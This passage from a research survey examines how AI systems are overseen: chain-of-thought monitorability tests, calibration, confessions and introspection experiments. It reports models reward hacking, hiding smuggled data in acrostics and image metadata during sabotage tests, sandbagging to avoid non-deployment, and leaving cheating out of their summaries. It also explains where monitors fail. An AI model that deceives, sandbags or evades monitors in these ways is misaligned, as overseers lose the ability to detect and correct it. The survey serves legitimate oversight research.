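*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) was the early result that led many researchers to take this channel seriously. The OpenAI team studied a reasoning model that was trained to program with rewards for code that passed tests. The model sometimes found ways to pass the tests without solving the problem, which researchers call *reward hacking*. GPT-4o, a weaker model, monitored it by reading its chain of thought and flagging the cheating. GPT-4o performed far better as a monitor when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only the actions.

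That last finding matters because if a monitor had to be as capable as the model it watches, developers would have no trusted monitor for their newest model. Baker and colleagues' result suggests that reading a stronger model's plan is easier than reconstructing it from the model's code. However, they studied one kind of misbehaviour, in tasks where a model had little reason to hide its cheating. They also found that training a model against such a monitor could teach it to hide its intent.

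They also argued that researchers should shift to measuring monitorability, which is how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from its written reasoning. Much previous work had concerned faithfulness, the degree to which that reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Nobody can read a model's internal computation well enough to measure faithfulness directly. Monitorability is easier to test because researchers can compare the monitor's predictions with what the model did.

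### OpenAI's tests of monitorability

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), also at OpenAI, built a large set of such comparisons in *Monitoring Monitorability*, with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In each evaluation, a model performs a task, a monitor answers a question about what the model did, and the researchers check that answer against the truth.

| Kind of test | What the researchers set up | What the monitor has to work out |
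|---|---|---|
| Intervention | A controlled change, such as a hint in the question | Whether the change influenced the model's answer |
| Process | A task with few valid routes, such as a problem that needs a certain theorem | Which steps the model took |
| Outcome-property | A task where they can measure some property of the output, such as whether the code cheats | Whether the output has that property |

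They score each monitor with a measure called *g-mean²*. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines it as the monitor's sensitivity multiplied by its specificity, which comes to

g-mean² = detection rate × (1 − false-alarm rate)

A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because its false-alarm rate is 1, and a monitor that flags nothing also scores 0. A monitor that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the most that guessing can achieve.

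The product is a fair way to compare channels but a poor guide to staffing, because it ignores how rare harmful actions are. Anthropic's fast filter would score 0.934 × 0.915 = 0.85, slightly better than its full pipeline at 0.83 × 0.996 = 0.83, although the pipeline let a reviewer with limited time catch more harmful actions.

In intervention tests, a model that answers correctly after receiving a hint might have answered correctly without it, and a monitor should not be penalized for failing to attribute those answers to the hint. Researchers therefore run each question with and without the hint. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a score that corrects for this. If a model succeeds in 20% of runs without a hint and 80% with it, the hint accounts for at least 60 of those 80 percentage points, or three quarters of the successes. A monitor that attributes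 60% of the successful runs to the hint then scores 0.6/0.75 = 0.8. But the score doesn't penalize false alarms, so a monitor that attributed every run to the hint would get the maximum score.

### Actions, reasoning or both

OpenAI runs its tests with monitors that are given only the model's actions and outputs, only its reasoning, or everything. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) was the first report on a standard model release to include this comparison. The company has since published results for older models and says it is releasing datasets and code so that other developers can run the tests.

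| | GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model used as the monitor | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Monitors that read the reasoning, against monitors that see actions only | Substantially better | Substantially better |
| Effect of longer reasoning | Generally easier to monitor | Generally easier to monitor |
| Score from reasoning alone, against earlier models | Somewhat below GPT-5 Thinking, slightly above GPT-5.2 Thinking | Below GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths |

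The length of the reasoning strongly affects the scores, so OpenAI plots them as curves against length. OpenAI also changed the monitor between the two cards. Comparisons within each card are therefore more informative than comparisons between them. The results in both cards support the main claim of people who favour this channel, that reasoning gives a monitor much more information than actions alone.

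Longer reasoning probably helps because it gives the model more room to mention whatever the monitor needs. Guan and colleagues concluded that a developer could replace a large model that reasons little with a smaller one that reasons for longer, get similar performance, and find it easier to monitor. This is one of the few ways a developer can use more computing to improve monitorability. However, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applied the published tests to a model that generates text differently from ordinary transformers, and found it about as easy to monitor as a standard Gemma model, although its reasoning was shorter in every test. The content of the reasoning evidently matters more than its length. In Astra's case, most of the decline came from short or nearly empty reasoning that left out the evidence.

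Monitors that read the model's reasoning still benefit from seeing its actions. OpenAI also gave Astra programming tasks and told it to carry out some sabotage on the side and hide it. Monitors that could see the model's actions did significantly better on these tasks than monitors that read only its reasoning. Astra almost never got past a monitor that saw everything and was built for that test, but OpenAI had designed that monitor to catch as much as possible, with little concern for false alarms. The reviewer with 50 readings a day would need some further way of sorting the flagged cases to use it.

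Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol when monitors saw only actions, but this was because it was worse at hiding them, not because it was more open. On one test, both models smuggled the same confidential figures out in a document. Sol hid them in acrostics, captions and image metadata, while Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments.

The GPT-5.4 card describes a different problem, with a test that gave the model a hint through its stored memory. The model's reasoning often referred to the hint and appeared to use it, and the monitor flagged those runs. But a second model, which graded the final answers, found that the hint had no effect on many of them, so the test counted those flags as false alarms. OpenAI concluded that this disagreement between grader and monitor may have caused much of the apparent decline on the test, and withdrew it along with another test that had similar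 problems. The episode is fairly reassuring about the model but less so about the measurement, because the test counts a grader's mistake as the monitor's.

### How much the reasoning adds

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, give the value of this channel an exact definition. They compare two ideal monitors that make the best possible use of what they see. One sees only the prompt. The other sees the prompt and the reasoning. Each has to decide whether the model's output has a certain property, such as cheating on a test, and its accuracy is the share of cases it gets right. *Uplift*, written δ, is the difference:

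δ = accuracy with prompt and reasoning − accuracy with prompt only

Uplift depends on how much the reasoning tells a reader about the property. The standard measure for this is *mutual information*, the average reduction in uncertainty about one thing from learning another. Call the prompt *X*, the reasoning *Z* and the property *Y*. Anwar and colleagues prove that

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 × *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*))

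where *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) is the mutual information between the property and the reasoning, given the prompt. The lower limit holds because an ideal monitor can always ignore reasoning that doesn't help. The upper limit means that reasoning with no information about the property cannot improve a monitor at all.

A constructed case shows the sizes involved. An agent attempts the same coding task 1,000 times and cheats in 200 of them. Its reasoning sometimes mentions a way around the tests:

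| | Cheated | Did not cheat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions a way around the tests | 150 | 40 | 190 |
| Reasoning does not mention one | 50 | 760 | 810 |

A monitor that sees only the prompt, which is the same in every run, can do no better than always guess "did not cheat", which is right 80% of the time. A monitor that reads the reasoning can guess "cheated" whenever the text mentions a way around the tests, and "did not cheat" otherwise. It is right in 150 + 760 = 910 runs, or 91%, so the uplift is 0.11.

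The uncertainty before reading is −0.2 ln 0.2 − 0.8 ln 0.8 = 0.500 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). By the same formula, the uncertainty after reading is 0.515 nats for runs that mention a way around the tests and 0.232 for the others, for a weighted average of 0.19 × 0.515 + 0.81 × 0.232 = 0.285. The mutual information is the difference, 0.215 nats, so the upper limit is √(2 × 0.215) = 0.66.

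The true uplift of 0.11 is well below the limit, but the limit is not much use here, because a monitor that is right 80% of the time without the reasoning cannot gain more than 0.20 in accuracy from any source. The formula would give a tighter limit only if the mutual information fell below 0.02 nats. It is most useful when the mutual information is close to zero, because it proves that uninformative reasoning cannot improve any monitor's accuracy.

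Accuracy is also a poor measure when harm is rare. The monitor flagged 8 of the 10 harmful actions among the reviewer's 1,000, along with about 40 harmless ones, so about five in six flagged actions were harmless. An ideal monitor that had only these flags as evidence and had to answer yes or no would therefore call all 1,000 actions harmless. It would be right 99% of the time, the same as with no evidence, so its uplift would be zero. Yet the flags let the reviewer catch 16 times as many harmful actions. Someone who used this kind of uplift to decide whether to preserve a channel could discard a very valuable one.

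Developers use "uplift" for a different comparison, which Davies and Bearman define as the gap between monitors that can read the model's reasoning and monitors that see only its actions. This is closer to the choice an overseer faces. In their audit of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, uplift was the only one of five indicators that all three companies disclosed in full. However, the companies used different tasks and metrics, so outsiders cannot compare their figures.

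Anwar and colleagues assume that the property being monitored depends only on the prompt and the output. If so, the reasoning gives an ideal monitor that has already seen the output no further information about the property, and the developers' kind of uplift would be zero. The gains that OpenAI measures must therefore arise because real monitors are not ideal or because the assumption does not always hold. A real monitor may miss a problem in a thousand lines of code that one sentence of the reasoning states openly. And some properties that overseers care about, such as whether a model failed on purpose, depend on why the model produced an output, which may not be clear from the output itself. This second source of uplift is the better argument for reading the reasoning, because a more capable monitor of actions could eventually remove the first.

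### Informative about the wrong thing

The necessity argument implies that reasoning carries information about the output, since the model needed it to get there. Anwar and colleagues show that this is a necessary condition for uplift but not a sufficient one. Writing *O* for the output, they split the information into two parts:

*I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*) = *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) + *I*(*O*; *Z* | *Y*, *X*)

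The left side is everything the reasoning reveals about the output. The right side splits this into what the reasoning reveals about the monitored property and what it reveals about the rest of the output. If the left side is zero, both parts are zero and the monitor gains nothing. But the left side can be large while the part about the property is zero. For example, a programming agent might plan its functions, variable names and file layout in enough detail for a reader to predict most of the code, but never mention whether the code works only for the inputs in the tests.

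A model that needs written reasoning to do a task may not need it to misbehave, so Emmons, Jenner and colleagues made the bad behaviour itself difficult. In deployment nobody controls how difficult the misbehaviour is, and a model may do a hard job honestly in a long chain of thought and then add one easy, harmful step that needs no written reasoning.

### Misreading the reasoning and misjudging the behaviour

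A real monitor may miss evidence even when it is in the text. Anwar and colleagues distinguish two types of error and prove that their sum limits how far a monitor can fall short of the ideal.

The *information gap* is the error that arises when a monitor misreads the reasoning and so forms the wrong expectation of what the model will do. It grows when a model uses private shorthand or hides a message in innocent-looking text. The *elicitation error* arises when the monitor misjudges the behaviour. A monitor with a large elicitation error would struggle to identify the problem even if it knew exactly what the model was going to do, perhaps because it isn't capable enough or because its instructions define the problem vaguely. Anthropic's monitor made this kind of error when it took "clean up the PR" as consent.

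Developers can reduce the elicitation error with a more capable monitor, more computing time for each case, or clearer instructions. To reduce the information gap, they need a monitor that understands the particular model better, and the best candidate is the model itself. A copy of the model that predicts its own outputs has no information gap by definition. Anwar and colleagues use this to explain an earlier finding that a model trained to hide messages in its reasoning was its own best monitor. But a copy may also share the original's goals, and Davies and Bearman say that a working monitor must not collude with the model it monitors.

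Anwar and colleagues expect the elicitation error to dominate for current models, because these models are still poor at hiding messages in ordinary text. OpenAI likewise found no sign that Astra can hide messages this way. If Anwar and colleagues are right, most failures today are errors of judgement by the monitor, and better monitors could fix many of them without changing the models being watched.

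### Legibility and coverage

Running a full suite of monitorability tests takes a lot of computing. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) propose a check developed by Google DeepMind that takes less computing. They prompt a capable model to score each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on two qualities.

*Legibility* is whether a person with the user's language skills can follow the text. Gibberish and reasoning in a different language from the prompt score 0, and text that is easy to follow throughout scores 4. *Coverage* is whether the text contains all the steps a person with the user's expertise would need to reach the same output. A clear chain of thought that only announces an intention to solve the problem has almost no coverage, while a complete proof in a code that an expert could decipher can have full coverage but no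 legibility.

Emmons and colleagues grade a model's written reasoning only on hard problems that it solved. On an easy problem, the text may have nothing to do with how the model found the answer. In a failed attempt, the reasoning may be confused because the problem was too hard for the model, which is little evidence of how open the model is. They also accept detours and mistakes, as long as the necessary steps are there.

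To check the grader, they damaged good chains of thought on purpose. Encoding the text or rewriting it in an invented language sharply reduced its legibility score, and removing steps reduced its coverage score while often leaving legibility high. They then graded five reasoning models on difficult science, mathematics and puzzle questions:

| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
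| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

These scores are so close to perfect that the check is better suited to detecting deterioration than to ranking models. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and a high score doesn't guarantee that a model will be easy to monitor. Google DeepMind describes the reasoning of Gemini 4 Argon, a newer model announced in September 2026, as "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation", but Davies and Bearman report that the company also finds the model harder to monitor than its predecessors. Emmons and colleagues present the two qualities as early warnings about a model's default behaviour, not as tests of a model that is trying to deceive.

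A full coverage score also depends on whether someone can follow the steps, and following an argument is easier than noticing that it is wrong.

### Sound conclusions from unsound arguments

The hardest case for a monitor is a bad argument with an acceptable conclusion. A program that cheats can pass its tests, and an overseer who checks only the result will approve it. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) looked for naturally occurring cases like this in physics. They had three frontier models each solve 79 difficult questions in numbered steps, which gave 237 solutions. They then combined the judgement of physicists and AI systems to decide whether each answer was correct and where the first mistake occurred. They found that 130 solutions were sound, 83 reached a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer but contained an error along the way.

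Eight models then acted as monitors, and their results varied widely when they weren't given the correct answer. The last column is the product of the published rates, which is the score OpenAI uses.

| Monitor | Flawed solutions flagged | Sound solutions flagged | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% | 4% | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 18% | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 46% | 0.35 |
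| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97% | 92% | 0.08 |

The best monitors were useful but not very dependable, and the weakest flagged almost everything. All eight were much worse at locating the error in a solution than at detecting that there was one, and on average they identified the first false step in only 26% of the flawed solutions. This is difficult for experts too. When the physicists and the AI reviewers both named a first error, they chose the same step only about half the time.

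Yeadon and colleagues then gave the monitors the correct answer, with a warning that a correct answer does not imply sound reasoning. Average *balanced accuracy*, the mean of the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of sound ones passed, rose from 64% to 80%. Nearly all of the improvement in finding errors came from solutions with wrong answers, where a monitor only has to compare the solution's answer with the correct one. Of the 24 solutions with a right answer but faulty reasoning, the monitors caught about 52% without the answer and 44% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Flagging every wrong answer without checking the reasoning would have scored 89% but missed all 24 of these solutions.

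In a second experiment, the researchers gave the monitors solutions with wrong answers and told them those answers were correct. The share of solutions the monitors flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they had no answer. In more than half of the cases where a monitor had previously found the exact step that was wrong, it now passed the solution. Capable monitors were affected too, with Fable 5's flagging rate falling from 83% to 19%. When the researchers gave the monitors sound solutions but told them that a different, false answer was correct, the monitors flagged many more of these solutions and usually blamed a step in the middle of the argument that contained no error.

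The 52% figure is rough because the critical group had only 24 solutions. The errors were ordinary slips by models that were not hiding anything, and in 22 of the 24 solutions the mistake did not undermine the argument for the final answer. A monitor might do better with a larger flaw, or worse with one that a model had deliberately disguised.

For overseers, a passing test works much like the certified answer. Once a monitor is told that the code passed, both the monitor and the person who reads its verdict have a reason to stop looking. One simple precaution is to have the monitor judge the reasoning before it sees the result. Yeadon and colleagues tried a version of this in which each monitor gave a verdict, then saw the correct answer and could revise. It located errors better than either of the other arrangements, at 42%, but the monitors also withdrew some correct flags after seeing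 that the answer was right, so an overseer would do well to keep the first verdict on record.

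## The case for having the system report its own doubts and errors

A monitor that reads a chain of thought has to find problems itself, and Yeadon and colleagues found that monitors often miss them. A system that reported its own doubts would spare overseers much of that search, and it often has the relevant information before anyone else. For example, an agent that has read a whole code base has seen which parts depend on the one it is about to change, and the agent that tried to delete the shared branches had access to the user's ambiguous request. People who favour this channel want the system to ask a person when it is unsure and to report its mistakes afterwards.

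### A rule for asking

Suppose an agent is about to act, and the probability that the action is right is *p*. A wrong action causes a loss *L*. Asking a person costs *c*, which covers their time and the delay. If the person always gives the right answer, asking costs *c* whatever happens, while acting alone costs (1 − *p*) × *L* on average. The agent should therefore ask when

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*

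or equivalently when *p* is below 1 − *c*/*L*. With a loss of 100 and a cost of 5, the agent should ask whenever its confidence is below 95%. The threshold rises to 99.5% for a loss of 1,000 and falls to 50% for a loss of 10. An agent that is 97% sure should rename a local file without asking, but should stop before it deletes something that colleagues share.

The agent has to apply this rule to its own estimate of *p*, which may be wrong. An agent that claims 97% confidence expects to lose 3 by acting, which is less than the 5 it would lose by asking, so it does not ask. If it is actually right only 85% of the time, it loses an average of 15 per action, three times what it would lose by asking every time. Underconfidence does less harm, because it can never waste more than the 5 lost by asking, whereas overconfidence can lose almost all of *L*. For example, an agent that is right 99% of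 the time but claims 90% loses 5 on each question, when acting would have lost an average of 1.

The person's answer may also be wrong. If people catch only a share *d* of the wrong actions they are asked about, the benefit of asking shrinks to (1 − *p*) × *d* × *L*. With overseers like Anthropic's paid testers, who caught 13.6%, asking in the example is worthwhile only when the agent's confidence is below 63%, rather than 95%. Careless review makes asking less worthwhile even when the agent's estimate of its own uncertainty is accurate.

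### How researchers measure calibration

A system has good *calibration* when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. To check this, researchers collect many answers with a stated confidence for each, sort them into bins such as 80–89% and 90–100%, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. The *expected calibration error*, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

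ECE = Σ (*n*/*N*) × |accuracy − confidence|

where *n* is the number of answers in a bin and *N* is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It claims 95% confidence on 80 of them and gets 68 right, which is 85%. It claims 60% on the other 20 and gets 12 right, which is exactly 60%. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08. That looks small, but the whole error lies among the answers where the model would not ask for help.

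Good calibration is not enough to make an agent useful. Take two agents that are each right 85% of the time. One claims 85% confidence in every action, so it is perfectly calibrated. But if the threshold is 95%, it asks every time, at a cost of 5 per action. The other can tell exactly which of its actions are wrong and asks only about those, at an average cost of 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 per action. Researchers measure this ability to separate right from wrong with the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The *Brier score*, which reflects both calibration and separation, is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better.

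### Calibration in current models

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) includes all the figures in this table except the last column, which is the Brier score a model would get by giving its own average accuracy as its confidence on every question.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
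| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The top four models do clearly better than a baseline that gives every answer the same confidence, so their stated confidence helps identify which answers are wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence doesn't help with this, and an overseer would be better off ignoring Flash-Lite's. Newer models are mostly better calibrated, though progress has been uneven. Claude Opus's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.124 in version 4.1 to 0.141 in version 4.5, then fell to 0.069 in version 4.6. A human tester had a lower ECE than any of the models.

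The asking rule depends most on the answers given with very high confidence, because the agent acts on those without asking. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that none of the models it tested were well calibrated overall on a proof task. The best three had average calibration errors of 0.12 or 0.13, but at the highest confidence level the error was 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1. A 95% threshold leaves a margin of only 5 percentage points, so on these tasks the rule would work well with GPT-5.2 and badly with Gemini 3.1.

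A later OpenAI model did much worse on a different task. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested agents on question answering. In one condition, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with a stated confidence of 90% or more. Its confidence in these answers averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% of them were right. If each wrong answer caused a loss of 100, the stated confidence would imply an average loss of 1.5 per answer. The actual average would be 17, slightly worse than for the overconfident agent in the example. In another condition, only one of the five answers with a confidence between 60% and 89% was right. Lower confidence was a good warning when it appeared, but another 22 wrong answers had a confidence of 90% or more. Claude Fable 5 spread its confidence over a wider range.

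The wording of the request also affects the numbers. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studied models that judge other text, and its prompts reduced calibration error on every model tested. A developer can therefore improve this channel somewhat without retraining anything. (Whether people interpret "97% sure" as intended is another matter.)

Ideally, a system would also know before it starts whether it can do a task. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each. After an audit removed 13, the model attempted the other 87. The AUROC was 0.714, so a conjecture it settled had a higher forecast than one it failed to settle about 71% of the time.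 Such forecasts would help someone decide which attempts to review first. The asking rule would also require that a forecast of 80% mean an 80% chance, which the AUROC does not establish.

### Confessions

A system can also report errors after it has finished, but its ordinary summary may leave them out, as GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries often left out its cheating. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to give a separate, more candid account:

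1. The model answers the user. OpenAI rewards the answer in the usual way, for correctness, helpfulness, style and other qualities.
2. A system message then requests a confession. The model lists the explicit and implicit instructions that its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.
3. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty. It considers whether the list is complete, whether the assessment is accurate and whether the uncertainties are covered.
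4. This score affects only the confession. An admission of cheating can increase the reward for the confession and cannot reduce the reward for the answer.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the sentences did not reliably match those lengths. The labels could fool a grader that was bad at counting. In its confession, the model reported that it had not followed the instruction.

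Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, use an example to explain why a model that cheats on a task might still confess honestly. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a cheat, so cheating earns more reward. Suppose a lie in the confession also has a 50% chance of fooling its grader. An honest confession is easy to write and to check, because the model can point to the line where it cheated. If the grader accepts honest confessions more than 50% of the time, honesty earns more reward than lying. The grader therefore doesn't have to be good at detecting lies, as long as it is better at recognising true admissions.

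OpenAI tested this by training a model on word-count tasks, using a weak grader for both its answers and its confessions. The model learned to fool the grader with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all of its failures. This is good evidence for the argument, but the case is a favourable one because anyone can prove that a word count is wrong. An agent that has slanted a research summary towards a preferred conclusion can't point to a single line as proof, so the grader might find an honest confession no easier to verify than a false denial.

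OpenAI then tested a version of GPT-5 Thinking on datasets that were unlike those used in training and were designed to provoke cheating, hallucination, broken instructions and scheming. On average, the model failed both to comply and to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI defines this as a share of all cases, not of violations. If the model had failed to comply in half of all cases, it would have left about 9% of its violations unconfessed, and if it had failed to comply in a fifth, 22%.

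Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer training run. Training made the model much more likely to state plainly that it had failed an objective when it had misbehaved. When it had behaved well, its reports were mostly accurate even before training. Results appeared to get worse on one test, in which the model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50% and sometimes got answers wrong on purpose. In most of the apparent failures to confess, it admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not explain that it was trying to stay under the limit. An overseer who read only the confession would not learn that the model was sandbagging.

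Barak and colleagues regard confessions and chain of thought as complementary. A confession has a fixed format, so a model may answer every question honestly and never mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about. On OpenAI's monitorability tests, monitors that read confessions often did worse than monitors that read the chain of thought, although confessions improved the score in some cases. Many of those tests check whether a hint influenced the answer, which confessions were not designed to report. Confessions also work when the model writes no chain of thought, so they could remain useful if future models reason less in text. Because a confession comes after the model has acted, it could help someone restore a deleted branch but could not prevent the deletion.

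### Do models have access to their own states?

A model could produce a plausible self-report by guessing what a model in its position would probably be doing, so researchers test whether a change inside the model changes what it reports. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced an influential method called *concept injection* (Lindsey 2026, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*). He recorded a model's internal activity when it read a prompt about a word such as "bread", then subtracted its average activity for other words to get a numerical pattern that represented the concept. He told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it noticed anything. To succeed, the model had to report an injection before mentioning the word, and then identify the concept correctly. Requiring the report first ensured that the model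 could not infer the injection from seeing the word in its own output.

Two later papers tried the method on openly available models. Lederman and Mahowald used more than 800 concepts in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026). *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also tested the effect of removing the internal patterns associated with refusing requests.

| Model | Noticed an injection | Noticed and named it | False positives | Source |
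|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | | About 20% | 0 of 100 | Lindsey |
| Qwen3-235B | Up to 53.9% | Up to 13.9% | 0 of 30 | Lederman and Mahowald |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Up to 31.7% | Up to 12.9% | 0 of 50 | Lederman and Mahowald |
| Gemma3-27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* |
| Gemma3-27B, refusal removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* |

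The rates for Claude, Qwen and Llama come from the settings that worked best. Even so, a channel that catches a fifth of faults with no false alarms would be valuable to a reviewer who can read 50 actions a day. But the tests are too small to rule out false alarms. Zero false positives in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which would mean about 30 false alarms among the reviewer's 990 harmless actions.

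The models were also much better at noticing a disturbance than at identifying it. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it chose "apple" about three quarters of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. Some of its detections may not have been real. At one of the better settings, Qwen under injection also reported feeling that it had hands in 29% of trials, although it reported an injected thought more often. An overseer should probably take a model's report that something is wrong more seriously than its explanation of what is wrong.

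Most of these models also had information about what to look for. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 responses suggested real awareness of the injected concept. Oversight in practice is closer to this open-ended question, because overseers cannot describe a fault they don't yet know about.

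In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that the models may only be detecting that something is odd. They added trials that pushed the model towards a concept through the prompt, without directly altering its internal activity. Four open models often reported these as injections, even when told to distinguish prompting from injection. This weakens the claim that models monitor their own states, although a general alarm for unusual conditions could still help an overseer.

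Smaller models may not have even that. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the internal activity of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers were no better than chance (AUROC 0.5007). Yet in the two models where he trained a simple classifier on the same activity, it detected the change with 75% and 95.8% accuracy. The information was present, but the models did not report it. A model that Ferrara trained specifically to report such changes did so almost perfectly. Another model always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its confidence in that answer fell when he had altered its activity (AUROC 0.647). This is a small reason to ask models how sure they are as well as what happened.

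Models may also need less self-knowledge to pass these tests than their success suggests. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, showed a model nine sentences and altered its processing of one. At the best setting, the model identified the right sentence 89.6% of the time, against 11.1% by chance. When the researchers made the change at a later layer, accuracy fell to 37.7%. A simple classifier could locate the altered sentence with accuracy well above chance even in an untrained network. The change was therefore easy to detect, and a model could report it without any general ability to inspect its own reasoning.

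Other experiments come closer to testing whether a model can explain its choices, which is what overseers want to know. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained a model to choose products for fictional characters, each with hidden preferences, but never trained it to describe those preferences. At an early stage, its choices matched the intended preferences well, with a correlation of 0.82, but its descriptions matched its own choices poorly, with a correlation of 0.25. After more training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The model could act on a preference long before it could report it accurately. If this also happens in ordinary training, a model's self-reports might omit a newly learned bad habit just when developers most need to know about it.

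*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) is more favourable. It reports that frontier models have some access to their own behavioural tendencies that an outside observer lacks, though this ability varies between models and tasks. Taken together, the experiments support using self-reports as leads to investigate, but not accepting a model's account of its motives without other evidence.

### When a question carries information

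The rule for asking assumes that someone will act on the question. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) models what happens when the human might not. An AI system proposes an action and either goes ahead ("play") or asks. The human decides whether to "trust" the proposal or "oversee" it, and can override it only if the AI has asked. The AI knows whether the action is dangerous, and the human knows how much she would mind the consequences. Both receive the same reward, so neither has a reason to mislead the other.

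In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes a fast retrieval from a top shelf, and its sensors show that the shelf bracket is failing. A safe retrieval is worth 430 to the operator, a dangerous one is worth −840, and stopping the robot is worth 0. The operator can't see the bracket and believes that 30% of such retrievals are dangerous, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 from letting the robot continue.

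If she treats the robot's question as a formality, she still expects a payoff of 49 and lets the robot continue. Asking would lower the payoff by 100 without changing her decision, so the robot doesn't ask and goes ahead with a retrieval it has found to be dangerous. If she and the robot both understand that it asks only when it has found a danger, she learns about the bracket from the question. Her expected payoff drops to −840, and she stops the robot.

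The robot still doesn't know whether this operator cares enough about safety to stop it. If the probability that she does is *b*, it should ask when *b* × 840 > 100, that is, when *b* is above about 12%. This is the original rule with a different source of doubt. In the example *b* is 50%, so an understanding that questions mean danger is worth an average of 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 per retrieval. The operator's initial estimate of 30% doesn't affect the robot's threshold, because the question replaces that estimate.

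A question stops being informative if the robot asks too often. With these payoffs, the operator will stop the robot only if she thinks the chance of danger is above 430/1,270, or 34%. Suppose that 5% of retrievals are dangerous, and the robot asks about all of them and a share *a* of the safe ones. After a question, the chance of danger is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95*a*), which exceeds 34% only if *a* is below about 10%. If the robot asks about more of the safe retrievals than that, she won't stop it when it asks about a dangerous one. A coding agent that asks about every small choice could lose its user's attention in the same way.

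Repeated experience can restore the operator's attention. Tong shows that a question she ignores can still be worthwhile if it changes how she responds later. She can also learn from accidents. In the example, 90% of dangerous retrievals end with a dropped item or a toppled stack, so she would soon learn the truth, but the accidents would do serious damage.

Tong's model does not cover an AI whose goals conflict with its operator's, because the robot and operator share a reward. Ordinary training could create a milder conflict. Suppose a developer penalises an agent fully for every interruption but for only a tenth of the damage it causes. The agent then asks when (1 − *p*) × 10 > 5, which means when its confidence *p* is below 50%, although its overseers would want it to ask below 95%. OpenAI describes a related problem in which some training datasets reward a confident guess more than an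 honest admission of uncertainty.

### Errors that the system misses or hides

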